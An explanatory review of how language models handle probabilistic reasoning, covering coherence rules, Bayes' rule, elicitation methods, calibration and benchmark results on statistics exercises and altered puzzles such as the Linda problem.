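# Probabilistic reasoning in language models and its inconsistency under rephrasing

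## What probability theory requires and how a model states a probability

Probabilistic reasoning means working out how likely something is, such as whether a patient has a disease after a positive test or whether two countries will go to war within the year. People now put such questions to large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers study whether the models' probabilities are right and whether they stay consistent when a question is reworded.

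Language models sometimes give different probabilities for the same event when the question is rephrased. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at its low reasoning setting, how probable it was that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. The answer was 3%. When they asked in a separate chat whether the death toll from such conflict would "reach four figures" before 2027, the answer was 10%.

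Numbers like these can reflect three different faults, and a single pair of answers is not enough to tell which is present. First, an answer can be wrong, meaning far from the correct probability. At most one of 3% and 10% is correct, and possibly neither is. Second, an answer can be unstable, changing with the phrasing or at random. Filbry and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its choice of words, so even the first wording might have produced a different number on a second try. Variation across phrasings of one question is called rewording noise. Third, answers to different questions can contradict each other. In the same experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% probability to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and 55% to a non-Democrat winning, which add up to more than 100%. If a contradiction like this remains however the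 questions are worded, it is called persistent incoherence, and asking again will not remove it.

### The rules

Nothing in probability theory settles whether 3% or 10% is the better forecast of a war. The theory only restricts which numbers can stand together. Four of its rules matter most for tests of language models:

- The probabilities of an event and of its complement (the event not happening) sum to 1. A 30% chance of rain tomorrow leaves 70% for a dry day.
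- A conjunction is never more probable than either of its parts. "Rain and strong wind" cannot beat "rain".
- Logically equivalent statements have equal probability. "At least 1,000 deaths" and "a death toll of four figures or more" name one event and share one number.
- The law of total probability: $P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$, where z runs over the possible states of something unknown and $P(X\mid z)$ is the probability of X if z holds. If a factory closes in 20% of good years and 60% of bad ones, and half of all years are bad, it closes with probability 40%.

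The complement rule and the conjunction rule are special cases of two broader rules, which Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) also require in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. If exactly one of a list of outcomes must occur, their probabilities must sum to 1. If one event implies another, the implied event must be at least as probable. For example, a candidate who wins by at least 5% of the vote has also won by at least 1%, so a win by at least 1% must be at least as probable as a win by at least 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke this second rule in tests by Filbry and colleagues when it gave a probability of 60% to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, but 80% to Russia controlling at least 75%.

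These rules follow from dividing an event into cases that exclude each other and adding up their probabilities. Rain, for example, comes either with strong wind or without it, so the probabilities of those two cases add up to the probability of rain, and neither can exceed it. The law of total probability divides X in the same way, with one case for each value of z, and the case "z and X" has probability $P(z)P(X\mid z)$. Anyone who bets according to probabilities that break these rules can be offered a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens.

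The equivalence rule needs some care, because two phrasings that sound alike may name different events. One of the pairs that Filbry and colleagues treat as equivalent asks whether courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots or "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule for a few months without striking it down, so a model could fairly give the two different numbers. (Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 30% to blocking and 35% to striking down. That is still a fault, though of the nesting kind: a rule that a court has struck down is also blocked.)

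*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) illustrates the law of total probability with a fictional textile plant and three news sources that disagree on whether it will close by the end of the year. From the stated base rates and track records, the exact probability of closure is 0.307. The same result can be calculated from the reliability of one source, the Vigoum Gazette. The Gazette is careful with probability 0.258, in which case the plant closes with probability 0.114; it is careless with probability 0.742, in which case the plant closes with probability 0.374. The total probability of closure is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model that gave all four component probabilities correctly but answered the direct question with 0.40 would contradict itself, and an observer could see this without knowing the right answer.

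### Bayes' rule and the screening problem

Bayes' rule follows in one step. The probability that a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E both hold is $P(H)P(E\mid H)$, and it is equally $P(E)P(H\mid E)$. Setting the two equal and dividing by $P(E)$ gives

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{P(E)},\qquad P(E)=P(H)P(E\mid H)+P(\neg H)P(E\mid \neg H),$$

where the expression for $P(E)$ is the law of total probability again. $P(H)$ is the prior, $P(E\mid H)$ the likelihood and $P(H\mid E)$ the posterior. Writing the rule once for H and once for not-H, and dividing one by the other, makes $P(E)$ cancel and leaves the odds form:

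$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

The standard example is medical screening. In it, 1% of people have a disease (the prevalence), and a test comes out positive for 80% of those who have it (the sensitivity) and 10% of those who do not (the false positive rate). By the formula, the probability that a person with a positive result is ill is 0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.008 / 0.107, or about 7.5%. In odds, the person starts at 1 to 99, and the test is eight times as likely to be positive for the ill as for the healthy, so the result is 8 to 99. The same answer comes from counting people. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 8 of them test positive, while 990 are healthy and 99 of them test positive, so 8 of the 107 people who test positive are ill.

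Most people guess far too high. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses the same figures for breast cancer screening and notes that even physicians mistakenly give the sensitivity, 80%, as the answer. This error is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something was before the evidence came in. Psychologists have proposed stating such problems in counts of people instead of percentages, so that the base rate is harder to overlook.

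Early chatbots made the same error. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave a mammography problem to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard. ChatGPT-3.5 solved it with Bayes' rule in March 2023 but got it wrong in August. When the prompt described the test without figures and still asked for a number, Bard answered 80%, the usual sensitivity, instead of the correct 7.7%. We can infer little from these three-year-old systems about the models of late 2026, but a wrong answer that repeats a familiar quantity is still useful because it shows which part of the calculation was left out.

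Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in the odds form into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 at 50% and negative below it. The screening case starts at log(1/99), or −4.60. A positive test adds log 8, or 2.08, and the sum of −2.52 corresponds to 7.5%, as before. If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, a second positive result adds another 2.08 and raises the probability to 39%.

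The log-odds scale also magnifies differences between small probabilities. Potash points out that a move from 1% to 2% counts about as much as one from 33% to 50%. By that measure, Gemini's 3% and 10% are as far apart as 50% and 78%. Log-odds are infinite in size at 0 and 1, so a single answer of "0%" could dominate an average. Potash therefore counts anything below 1% as 1% and anything above 99% as 99%.

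### Accuracy, coherence and calibration

An answer is accurate if it is close to the correct one, and several probabilities are coherent if they agree with one another under the rules above. A model's answer can easily have one property without the other. If a model answers the screening problem with "80% ill, 20% healthy", its answer is coherent but badly wrong. If it answers "8% ill, 93% healthy", each probability is within about half a percentage point of the truth, but the answer is incoherent because the two add up to 101%.

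A third property is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match how often events happen. Of all the events that a model puts at 80%, about 80% should occur. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still contradict itself when questions are reworded. Suppose a model gives the probability of "yes" for ten yes-or-no questions. Under one wording, it gives 80% to five questions, four of which turn out "yes", and 20% to the other five, one of which turns out "yes". When all ten are reworded, the model moves two questions from the 80% group to the 20% group, one that turns out "yes" and one that turns out "no", and moves one of each kind the other way. Each group still has the same number of "yes" outcomes, so the model is perfectly calibrated under both wordings, even though it has given both 80% and 20% to the same event on four of the ten questions.

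Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, object to calibration as the main measure for this reason, and add that the result depends on which questions are in the test. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that common methods of estimating a model's confidence can score well on calibration and still give estimates that change when the prompt is reworded.

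Real forecasts are also hard to assess because nobody observes the correct probability of a one-off event, only whether it happened. Forecasting studies therefore often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), where lower is better. Even complete coherence does not guarantee accuracy, as Yuan and colleagues showed by applying several repairs to forecasts that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 made using retrieved news. One repair adjusted the forecasts mathematically until they obeyed the rules of probability, and another had a language model reconcile them without special training. Both eliminated every violation the team measured, but the first improved the Brier score by only 2.8% and the second made it 4% worse.

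### Getting a probability out of a model

Elicitation is the procedure a researcher uses to get a probability from a model, and the choice of procedure affects the number. The simplest procedure is to ask the model to write a probability. This works even without access to the model's internals, but written answers tend to cluster near 0% and 100%. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that if a model starts at 100% in a test of updating, supporting evidence cannot raise its estimate. Asking instead for five candidate estimates with weights reduced the share of extreme answers by 6.5 to 39 percentage points in each of the 15 model configurations Jhang tested, which ranged from Qwen3-8B with reasoning off to GPT-6.1 Sol.

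A researcher can also get a probability from a language model without asking it to write a number. At every step, the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher can ask a yes-or-no question, read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and rescale them to sum to 1. This method suits short answers but becomes laborious for answers of several tokens. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) also notes that most providers reveal probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

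The probability that a claim is true is easily confused with the probability of the sentence that states it. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) explains that sentence probability depends on surface form. Longer sentences are penalised and paraphrasing changes the result, whether or not the claim is likely to be true. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect two paraphrases to have similar probabilities as strings. The equivalence rule applies to events, so a model can assign a lower probability to the phrase "reach four figures" than to "at least 1,000" without breaking it.

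Another option is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers, though the counts may not reflect its degrees of belief. Someone who thinks one horse has a 40% chance of winning and every other horse has less will name that horse every time they are asked to pick the winner. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* found this pattern when it compared single choices of a travel destination with distributions that the model wrote out in full. The single choices fell within a narrow set of destinations at both temperatures tested, while the written distributions spread over many. Sampling is more useful for reducing noise in the probabilities a model writes. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), for instance, elicits each probability five times and takes the average.

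Finally, one can infer a probability from the bets a model accepts. Suppose a bet gains r points if an event occurs and loses one point otherwise. If the event has probability p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive exactly when p exceeds 1/(r + 1). *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) uses r = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that takes the bet at r = 9 and refuses it at r = 4 acts as if the probability is between 10% and 20%.

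The inference assumes that the model chooses only to maximize expected points. A refusal could equally reflect caution about gambling. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the decision was framed as a bet than when the prompt stated the threshold directly. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

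These procedures can disagree because they measure different things: what the model reports, how likely it is to produce a given word, which answer it favours, and how willing it is to act. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's written probabilities with its token probabilities on 30 hard science questions. The token probabilities varied more and differed moderately from the written ones. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) attributes part of the incoherence in its tests to the readout rather than to the model's underlying judgment. Any finding of incoherence therefore depends on both the model and the elicitation method.

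### Reasoning mode and the distance between distributions

Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model samples these steps at random, so it can reason differently about the same case each time and reach different conclusions. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several chains of reasoning about a case, then sampled several probabilities from each chain. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a case came from differences between the chains.

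Providers let users choose how much effort the mode uses, but the effort labels are hardly comparable across companies. In Potash's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol at "medium" used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer, while Grok 4.7 at "low" used about 7,200.

Reasoning can make a model's probability calculations much more accurate. Filbry and colleagues gave the open model Gemma 4 31B a measurement and four fictional protein classes that might have produced it, with equal prior probabilities and fully specified likelihoods. The exact posterior was 0.967 for one class, 0.033 for another and almost zero for the remaining two. With reasoning off, the model ranked the correct class highest but gave it only 0.643, and the runner-up 0.357. With reasoning on, it matched the exact posterior to three decimals.

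To score such an answer across all the hypotheses at once, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model's distribution q from the exact distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise. For the answer without reasoning, it is 0.967 × log(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × log(0.033/0.357), or about 0.32 with natural logarithms; for the answer with reasoning, it is 0. KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because swapping p and q changes the result (to about 0.59 for the answer without reasoning). Filbry and colleagues put the exact posterior first so that the penalty grows without limit as a model's probability for a still-possible hypothesis approaches zero. A Bayesian who assigns zero to a hypothesis can never raise that probability again, whatever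 evidence arrives later. To keep the score finite, they raise any probability below one in a million to one in a million before computing it.

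## Exercises and statistical tasks with one right answer

The simplest way to test probabilistic reasoning is to give a model problems with known answers and count how often it is right. These tests measure only accuracy. They range from exercises on Bayes' rule to proofs from statistics research papers. As of late 2026, the strongest models make few mistakes on the easier ones.

Leading AI systems are also strong at mathematics in general. *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reported perfect scores for systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school pupils. When one of today's best models contradicts itself about probabilities, it is therefore unlikely to be because it lacks mathematical skill.

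### Probabilities calculated from a text

Many of these exercises start from a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities with arrows that usually run from causes to effects. Each quantity has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its causes' values. Every other probability in the network follows from these tables by the rules of the previous section. To make a question, researchers put the tables into sentences, add some observations and ask for one probability.

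*Reasoning over Uncertain Text by Generative Large Language Models* (Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, 2024) tests models on probability problems about invented events. A typical sentence in its dataset, BLInD, gives the probability that a "grey event" is true if a "purple event" is false. Knowledge of the world doesn't help with these problems, so a model has to calculate the answer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly when they answered directly. They did much better when they translated the text into a Python program or a probabilistic logic program, which then did the calculation.

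BLInD's sentences all follow a few templates. Schrader, Lange and colleagues (2024) wanted more natural language in *QUITE* and used published networks on subjects such as car insurance, severe weather and mildew. Their test set has 230 questions, and describing a network takes 27 sentences on average. The questions require three kinds of reasoning. To illustrate them, suppose a car fails to start if and only if its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and each fault independently has a 10% probability.

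- Causal reasoning goes from cause to effect. If the battery is flat, the car will certainly fail.
- Evidential reasoning goes from effect to cause. The car fails with probability 19%, so a failure raises the probability of a flat battery from 10% to 10/19, or 53%.
- Explaining away involves a second cause. If the driver finds the tank empty, that accounts for the failure, and the probability of a flat battery falls back to 10%.

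The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered 37% of the questions correctly, and a prompt that led it through the calculation step by step made almost no difference. It could not have relied on background knowledge, because it got only 3% right when the researchers left out the sentences with the probabilities. All the language models that answered directly had more trouble with evidential reasoning and explaining away than with causal reasoning.

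An answer had to match the correct one to within one part in ten thousand, so a model that rounded too early could be marked wrong. But rounding cannot explain most of the failures. GPT-4 Turbo's root-mean-square error was about 0.30, compared with 0.36 for answering "50%" to every question.

Schrader and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to translate each sentence into ProbLog, a programming language for probabilities, and had a solver do the calculation. This system answered 54.5% of the questions correctly, well ahead of GPT-4 Turbo. It reached 87% when the researchers supplied correct translations of the probability sentences, leaving the model to translate only the observations and the question. Most of its errors therefore came from translating the probability sentences. GPT-4 Turbo also had trouble with translation when it wrote ProbLog without special training. About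 three quarters of its attempts produced no usable answer, but four out of five of the rest were right.

The best-known exercise of this kind is the mammography problem from the previous section. In the version that Talboy and Fuller gave to chatbots in 2023, 8 of 1,000 women have cancer and test positive, and 95 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is 8/103, or 7.8%. GPT-4 got it right by counting the women. Bard answered 10% in March and 7.83% in August, while ChatGPT-3.5 was right in March but answered "around 40-50%" in August. Each model answered only once per session, so chance may explain some of these changes.

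Most of the failures were on prompts without figures. Talboy and Fuller still marked these answers against 7.7%, the result they give for the version with figures. But "very few women" and "some of those women" do not determine a number, so these failures are weak evidence that the models can't use Bayes' rule.

Current models do far better on comparable tasks. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on hidden Bayesian networks of 10 to 30 quantities. Each model requested samples from the network and analysed them to answer questions, without seeing the probability tables. On 50 qualifying questions about causal effects, overall probabilities and conditional probabilities, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 100%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96%.

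GPT-6 Astra scored only 62%, below the much older Llama 3.3 70B at 88%. Its low score is more likely due to the test procedure than to poor knowledge of probability theory. These scores come from a set-up that split the work into separate stages for planning, analysis and interpretation. On the study's harder questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 41% in that set-up but 77% when it worked from a single prompt and could run code. Avena and colleagues (see the next section) found an average score of 0.96 on textbook exercises, so ordinary exercises now leave little room for improvement.

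### Inference from observed counts

The exercises above state the probabilities, but statisticians more often have to infer them from data. In *What Are the Odds?* (2024), Paruchuri and colleagues ran an early test of how well models understand distributions, using simple idealised ones. Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues cite that work in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (September 2025) as evidence that large models can reason about continuous distributions with proper guidance. Their own study covers discrete distributions, in which each quantity takes one of a few values.

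Suppose 20 observations of two quantities, X and Y, give these counts:

| | Y = C | Y = D |
|---|---|---|
| X = A | 7 | 3 |
| X = B | 4 | 6 |

Pournemat and colleagues set three tasks on data like these:

- **Mode identification** means naming the most frequent outcome. Here it is A with C. In the conditional version, the model considers only some of the data. Among the nine observations with Y = D, for example, the most frequent value of X is B.
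- **Maximum likelihood estimation** means finding the probabilities that would make the observed data most likely. For counts like these, they are simply the observed shares: 0.35 for A with C, and 6/9 for B if Y = D.
- **Sample generation** means producing new observations whose frequencies match the data.

The researchers scored the last two tasks by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. A model that answered "50% A, 50% B" for Y = D, where the correct shares are 33% and 67%, would have a distance of 0.17.

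Six models received problems with 12 to 54 possible outcomes and instructions not to write code. Each task used 100 prompts. The table shows how accuracy on the mode task fell as the number of outcomes grew, and how far each model's conditional estimates were from the correct shares.

| Model | Mode correct, 12 outcomes | Mode correct, 54 outcomes | Error of conditional estimates, 54 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
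| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 21% | 0.198 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93% | 65% | 0.177 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 95% | 86% | 0.100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 80% | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 97% | 0.084 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 96% | 0.016 |

Larger models did better, but the DeepSeek model, which was built for reasoning, clearly beat the Qwen model of about the same size. Conditional estimates were harder than joint ones for every model, because they require selecting the relevant counts and dividing by a new total. The evidence is mixed for the mode task, though Pournemat and colleagues say the conditional version was harder there too. With 54 outcomes, three of the six models did better on the conditional version, perhaps because it has fewer possible answers.

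Notation mattered too. The researchers replaced the outcome labels with words from ten categories, such as fruits, US states and car brands, while the task stayed the same. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy barely changed, Llama 3.3 70B's varied somewhat, and Qwen2.5 7B's dropped sharply for some categories. Performance could even change when the labels and the counts stayed the same and only their pairing changed. (A later section covers a related finding, that medical variable names raise error rates.)

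Pournemat and colleagues also report that performance fell by more than 60% as the context grew longer. This happened when the prompt listed the raw observations instead of their counts, so the model had to count them itself. Even Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini, which were nearly perfect when given counts, lost accuracy almost in proportion to the number of outcomes. GPT-4.1 mini recovered nearly all the lost accuracy when it could count with Python code. The drop therefore reflects difficulty with counting in long lists more than with probability, and the models tested are now well behind the best.

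When generating samples from the joint distribution, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini matched the target more closely than Python's random number generator did. True random samples scatter around the target, so the closer match suggests that the models were balancing their lists as they wrote them. Consistent with this, Pournemat and colleagues found that successive samples were correlated in every model's output. When they asked GPT-4.1 mini for one sample per prompt, it strongly favoured the common outcomes and rarely produced the rare ones.

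### Statistics as a subject

Broader tests cover statistics as universities teach it and analysts practise it. The largest, *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), contains more than 100,000 problems. About 22,000 are exercises from textbooks, exams and university courses, and the other 84,000 ask for proofs of theorems from journal articles. The proof problems have three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the prompt supplies the earlier results that the proof depends on. At the medium level, the model must prove those results as well, and at the hard level it must come up with them itself.

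For a 2026 revision of the paper, the team tested eight models on 1,000 exercises and 900 proof tasks. GPT-5.4-mini graded the open-ended answers step by step and gave partial credit, including for valid proofs that differed from the published one. The scores are percentages of the available points:

| Model | Textbook exercises | Research proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.8 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.7 | 55.2 |
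| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 89.7 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.6 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.2 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning) | 87.1 | 48.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 84.7 | 41.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.1 | 29.3 |

One of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's exercise scores must be wrong, because its overall 90.7 is higher than both of the averages that make it up, 89.7 at graduate level and 82.9 at undergraduate level. Even so, most of these models have nearly mastered the textbook material but lose about half the points on research proofs. GPT-5.4's lead on the proofs calls for some caution because a smaller model from the same company graded them. The low proof scores are also weak evidence about everyday probability judgments, because a long derivation can fail at many steps that don't involve such judgments.

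The dataset in *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff, 2026) includes this short textbook-level exercise. A company will buy a large order of cable sheaths only if there is conclusive evidence that the standard deviation of their thickness is below 0.05 mm. The task is to state which hypotheses the company should test and what the two possible errors are.

The buyer needs evidence that the sheaths are uniform enough, so the null hypothesis is that the standard deviation is at least 0.05 mm, and the alternative is that it is smaller. A Type I error, rejecting a true null hypothesis, would mean buying sheaths that vary too much. A Type II error, failing to reject a false one, would mean turning down sheaths that are uniform enough.

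To take the exercise one step further, suppose that 21 sheaths have a sample standard deviation of 0.04 mm and that thickness follows a normal distribution. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(n-1)s^2}{\sigma_0^2}=\frac{20\times 0.04^2}{0.05^2}=12.8.$$

At the 5% significance level, the company can reject the null hypothesis only if this figure is below 10.85. It is not, so the evidence is inconclusive, even though the sample's standard deviation is below the limit. A model that only compared 0.04 with 0.05 would wrongly reject the null hypothesis.

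Scores also depend heavily on how researchers put an exam together. *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. Scores ranged from 55% for Gemini 2.0 to 78% for Grok 4.3, and GPT-5.4 got 74%, well below its StatEval score on textbook exercises. But a third of the questions required reading an image, and some referred to the result of an earlier question that the prompt did not include. The researchers counted it as an error when a model replied that it lacked the information to answer, so a model could get a perfect score only by guessing some answers correctly.

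Analysts also have to choose a method and run it on real data. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has 404 questions on 18 topics, from confidence intervals to causal inference. About half come with a dataset, which the model analyses by calling functions from a toolkit of 35 statistical procedures. For example, it might have to pick the right test for comparing two variances, set the parameters and interpret the p-value. GPT-5.1 scored highest, with 68.6%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 66.3%. On the 18 questions about Bayesian methods, GPT-5.1 got 12 right and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 9.

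These scores understate what the models can do, for two reasons. To guard against memorised answers, the team reworked questions that two older models, Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, had answered correctly. It then kept mainly those that at least one of the two now got wrong, which deliberately made the test harder. Scores also depended on the software used to run the model. DeepSeek-V3 answered 54% of the practical questions correctly in the standard set-up and 85% with CrewAI, a framework for coordinating AI agents.

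StatABench also includes 30 open-ended projects from modelling competitions, in which an agent cleans the data, builds a model and writes a report. These have no single right answer, so Gemini 3 Pro graded the reports. The better of two agent systems, both running on DeepSeek-V3, averaged 62 out of 100 from Gemini and 61 from human graders.

Finally, some questions have a definite answer that the model cannot calculate. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 178 quantities from data on US health, jobs and company finance, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. The researchers combined these conditions at random so that few of the answers would appear in published text. The model has to estimate each figure from general knowledge and express its uncertainty as a probability distribution, in effect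 a prior.

Renda and colleagues compared the centre of this distribution with an estimate from a small random sample of the group. On average, a model's prior was about as accurate as an estimate from a sample of five. Results differed widely by subject. The estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than one from a sample of five for 74% of the health quantities, 51% of the financial ones and 37% of those about jobs. Against a sample of 30, it was closer for 38%, 51% and 9% respectively.

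Such priors are still useful as a starting point. When the researchers updated o4-mini's prior with five data points, the result was more accurate than an estimate from those points alone about 70% of the time in each of the three subjects. The models' stated uncertainty was less reliable. For a normal distribution, 80% of true values should lie within 1.3 standard deviations of the mean, but even the best models were so overconfident on company finance that covering 80% took about three. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so it does not establish how well current ones estimate.

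### What an answer key cannot detect

A correct answer may come from memory. In March 2023, Talboy and Fuller gave ChatGPT-3.5 the mammography problem without any figures, and it answered "approximately 7.7%". That is the answer Talboy and Fuller give for the version with figures, and variants of the problem have appeared in psychology papers for decades. The most natural explanation is that the problem was in the model's training data.

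Researchers try to prevent this with invented events, randomly combined conditions or recent sources, but none of these fully prevents it. For example, Lu and colleagues took their test proofs from articles published in 2024 and 2025, which may be in the training data of models released in 2026.

A model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When ChatGPT-3.5 solved the version with figures, it added 8/1,000 and 95/990 to get the share of women who test positive. The second fraction should have been 95/1,000, because the first is a share of all women and 990 counts only the healthy ones. This error changed the result from 7.8% to 7.7%, which happened to match the answer key. Step-by-step grading, as in StatEval, can catch such errors, which a comparison of final answers would miss.

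Most of these tests also use only one wording of each question. Even with a second wording, comparing total scores can miss inconsistency. A model that scores 90% on a set of exercises both before and after rewording may have missed the same tenth both times, or a different tenth each time, in which case its answers changed on a fifth of the questions. Renda and colleagues found that changing the system prompt, the temperature or the way they asked for the distribution made little difference to the overall quality of the estimates from o4-mini and GPT-4o. Individual estimates could still have changed a lot.

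*Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2024) gave an early indication that a single accuracy score can miss how readily a model changes its answers. It tested three models without a reasoning mode, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2, on 46 statistical puzzles and asked for answers without explanation. The models got between 52% and 61% right, compared with 39% for random guessing. When asked to think again carefully, GPT-4o mostly kept its answers, but the other two often changed theirs and became less accurate.

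The tests also don't check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. For example, a model gets full marks for answering that a patient has an 8% chance of being ill, but the exercise has no question about the chance that the same patient is healthy.

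## Famous puzzles disguised or altered

Models are especially likely to have memorised the solutions to famous puzzles, and researchers check for this in two ways. They can disguise a puzzle by changing its story but keeping its mathematical structure, in which case a model that has learned the method should still solve it. They can also alter a puzzle so that it looks like the famous one but has a different correct answer. This tests whether the model repeats the remembered solution, which is now wrong, instead of following the text.

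*Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* by Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) disguises the screening problem as a puzzle about an apple seller. His basket holds 54 red apples and 6 green ones. A blindfolded man who can tell the colours apart by touch with 85% accuracy takes an apple at random and declares it green. The prior is 10% and the likelihoods are 85% and 15%, so the probability that the apple is green is 0.1 × 0.85 / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 17/44, or about 39%.

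One altered puzzle is the old riddle about a cowboy who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), he rides out on Monday instead, so there is no trick, because three days after Friday is Monday.

### Linda and Bob

*A Peek into Token Bias* by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of token bias. It defines a model as having token bias if systematic changes to a problem's wording, but not its logic, shift the model's answers in a predictable direction.

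Much of the test material imitates the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Participants read that Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. They then judge whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. People tend to choose the second option, which breaks the conjunction rule.

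Jiang and colleagues generated 500 new problems of this kind and gave each one to a model twice, with a different solved example in the prompt. One example was the Linda problem and the other was a similar problem about a man called Bob. Let a be the number of problems that the model solves only with the Linda example, and b the number that it solves only with the Bob example. If the examples are equally helpful, a and b should be about the same. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

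$$z=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}.$$

Chance alone rarely produces a z above 2. For GPT-4 Turbo, a was 110 and b was 13, so z was 8.7. For GPT-4o, a was 14 and b was 18, which is no sign of bias, but they became 64 and 22 when the prompt also encouraged it to reason step by step. Across nine models and both kinds of prompt, 16 of 18 comparisons significantly favoured Linda.

Jiang and colleagues describe this as the effect of changing a name, but the Bob example differs in other ways too. Bob is a keen environmentalist, and the options are that he works for a renewable energy company or that he does so and also belongs to an environmental group. Both options suit him, whereas "bank teller" does not suit Linda, so his story is a weaker demonstration of the trap. The correct option also comes second in Bob's example but first in Linda's. The Linda example helps more in the experiment, but these other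 differences could be the reason.

Another of their experiments points to a more human kind of error. They took 400 conjunction problems and replaced the detail in the longer option with one unrelated to the story. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 360 of the problems wrong before this change and right after it, while the reverse happened with 5. A detail that fitted the story drew the model towards the wrong option, much as it does with people. With three solved examples, the counts fell to 1 and 0.

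These models are more than two years old, but the Linda problem still produces odd results. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a specialised model that chooses between fixed options and returns probabilities instead of text. In autumn 2026, Jev solved the original Linda problem in all 500 attempts. When the problem was edited to change the person, job and activist group, it gave the wrong answer all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

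A single edited item can exaggerate how often a model fails, though. On the researchers' 30 conjunction tasks, Jev chose the wrong option in 54% of 15,000 responses, which is bad but far from 100%. It was right every time on three brainteasers about races, chickens and children, adapted from well-known ones.

### Paradoxes and textbook exercises

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) collected the apple problem and others like it for a larger study, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* It uses 70 exercises in discrete probability, 50 of them from an Italian university textbook. The other 20 are counterintuitive, in that a plausible shortcut tends to give the wrong answer. The team adapted these from classic paradoxes and recreational mathematics or made them up.

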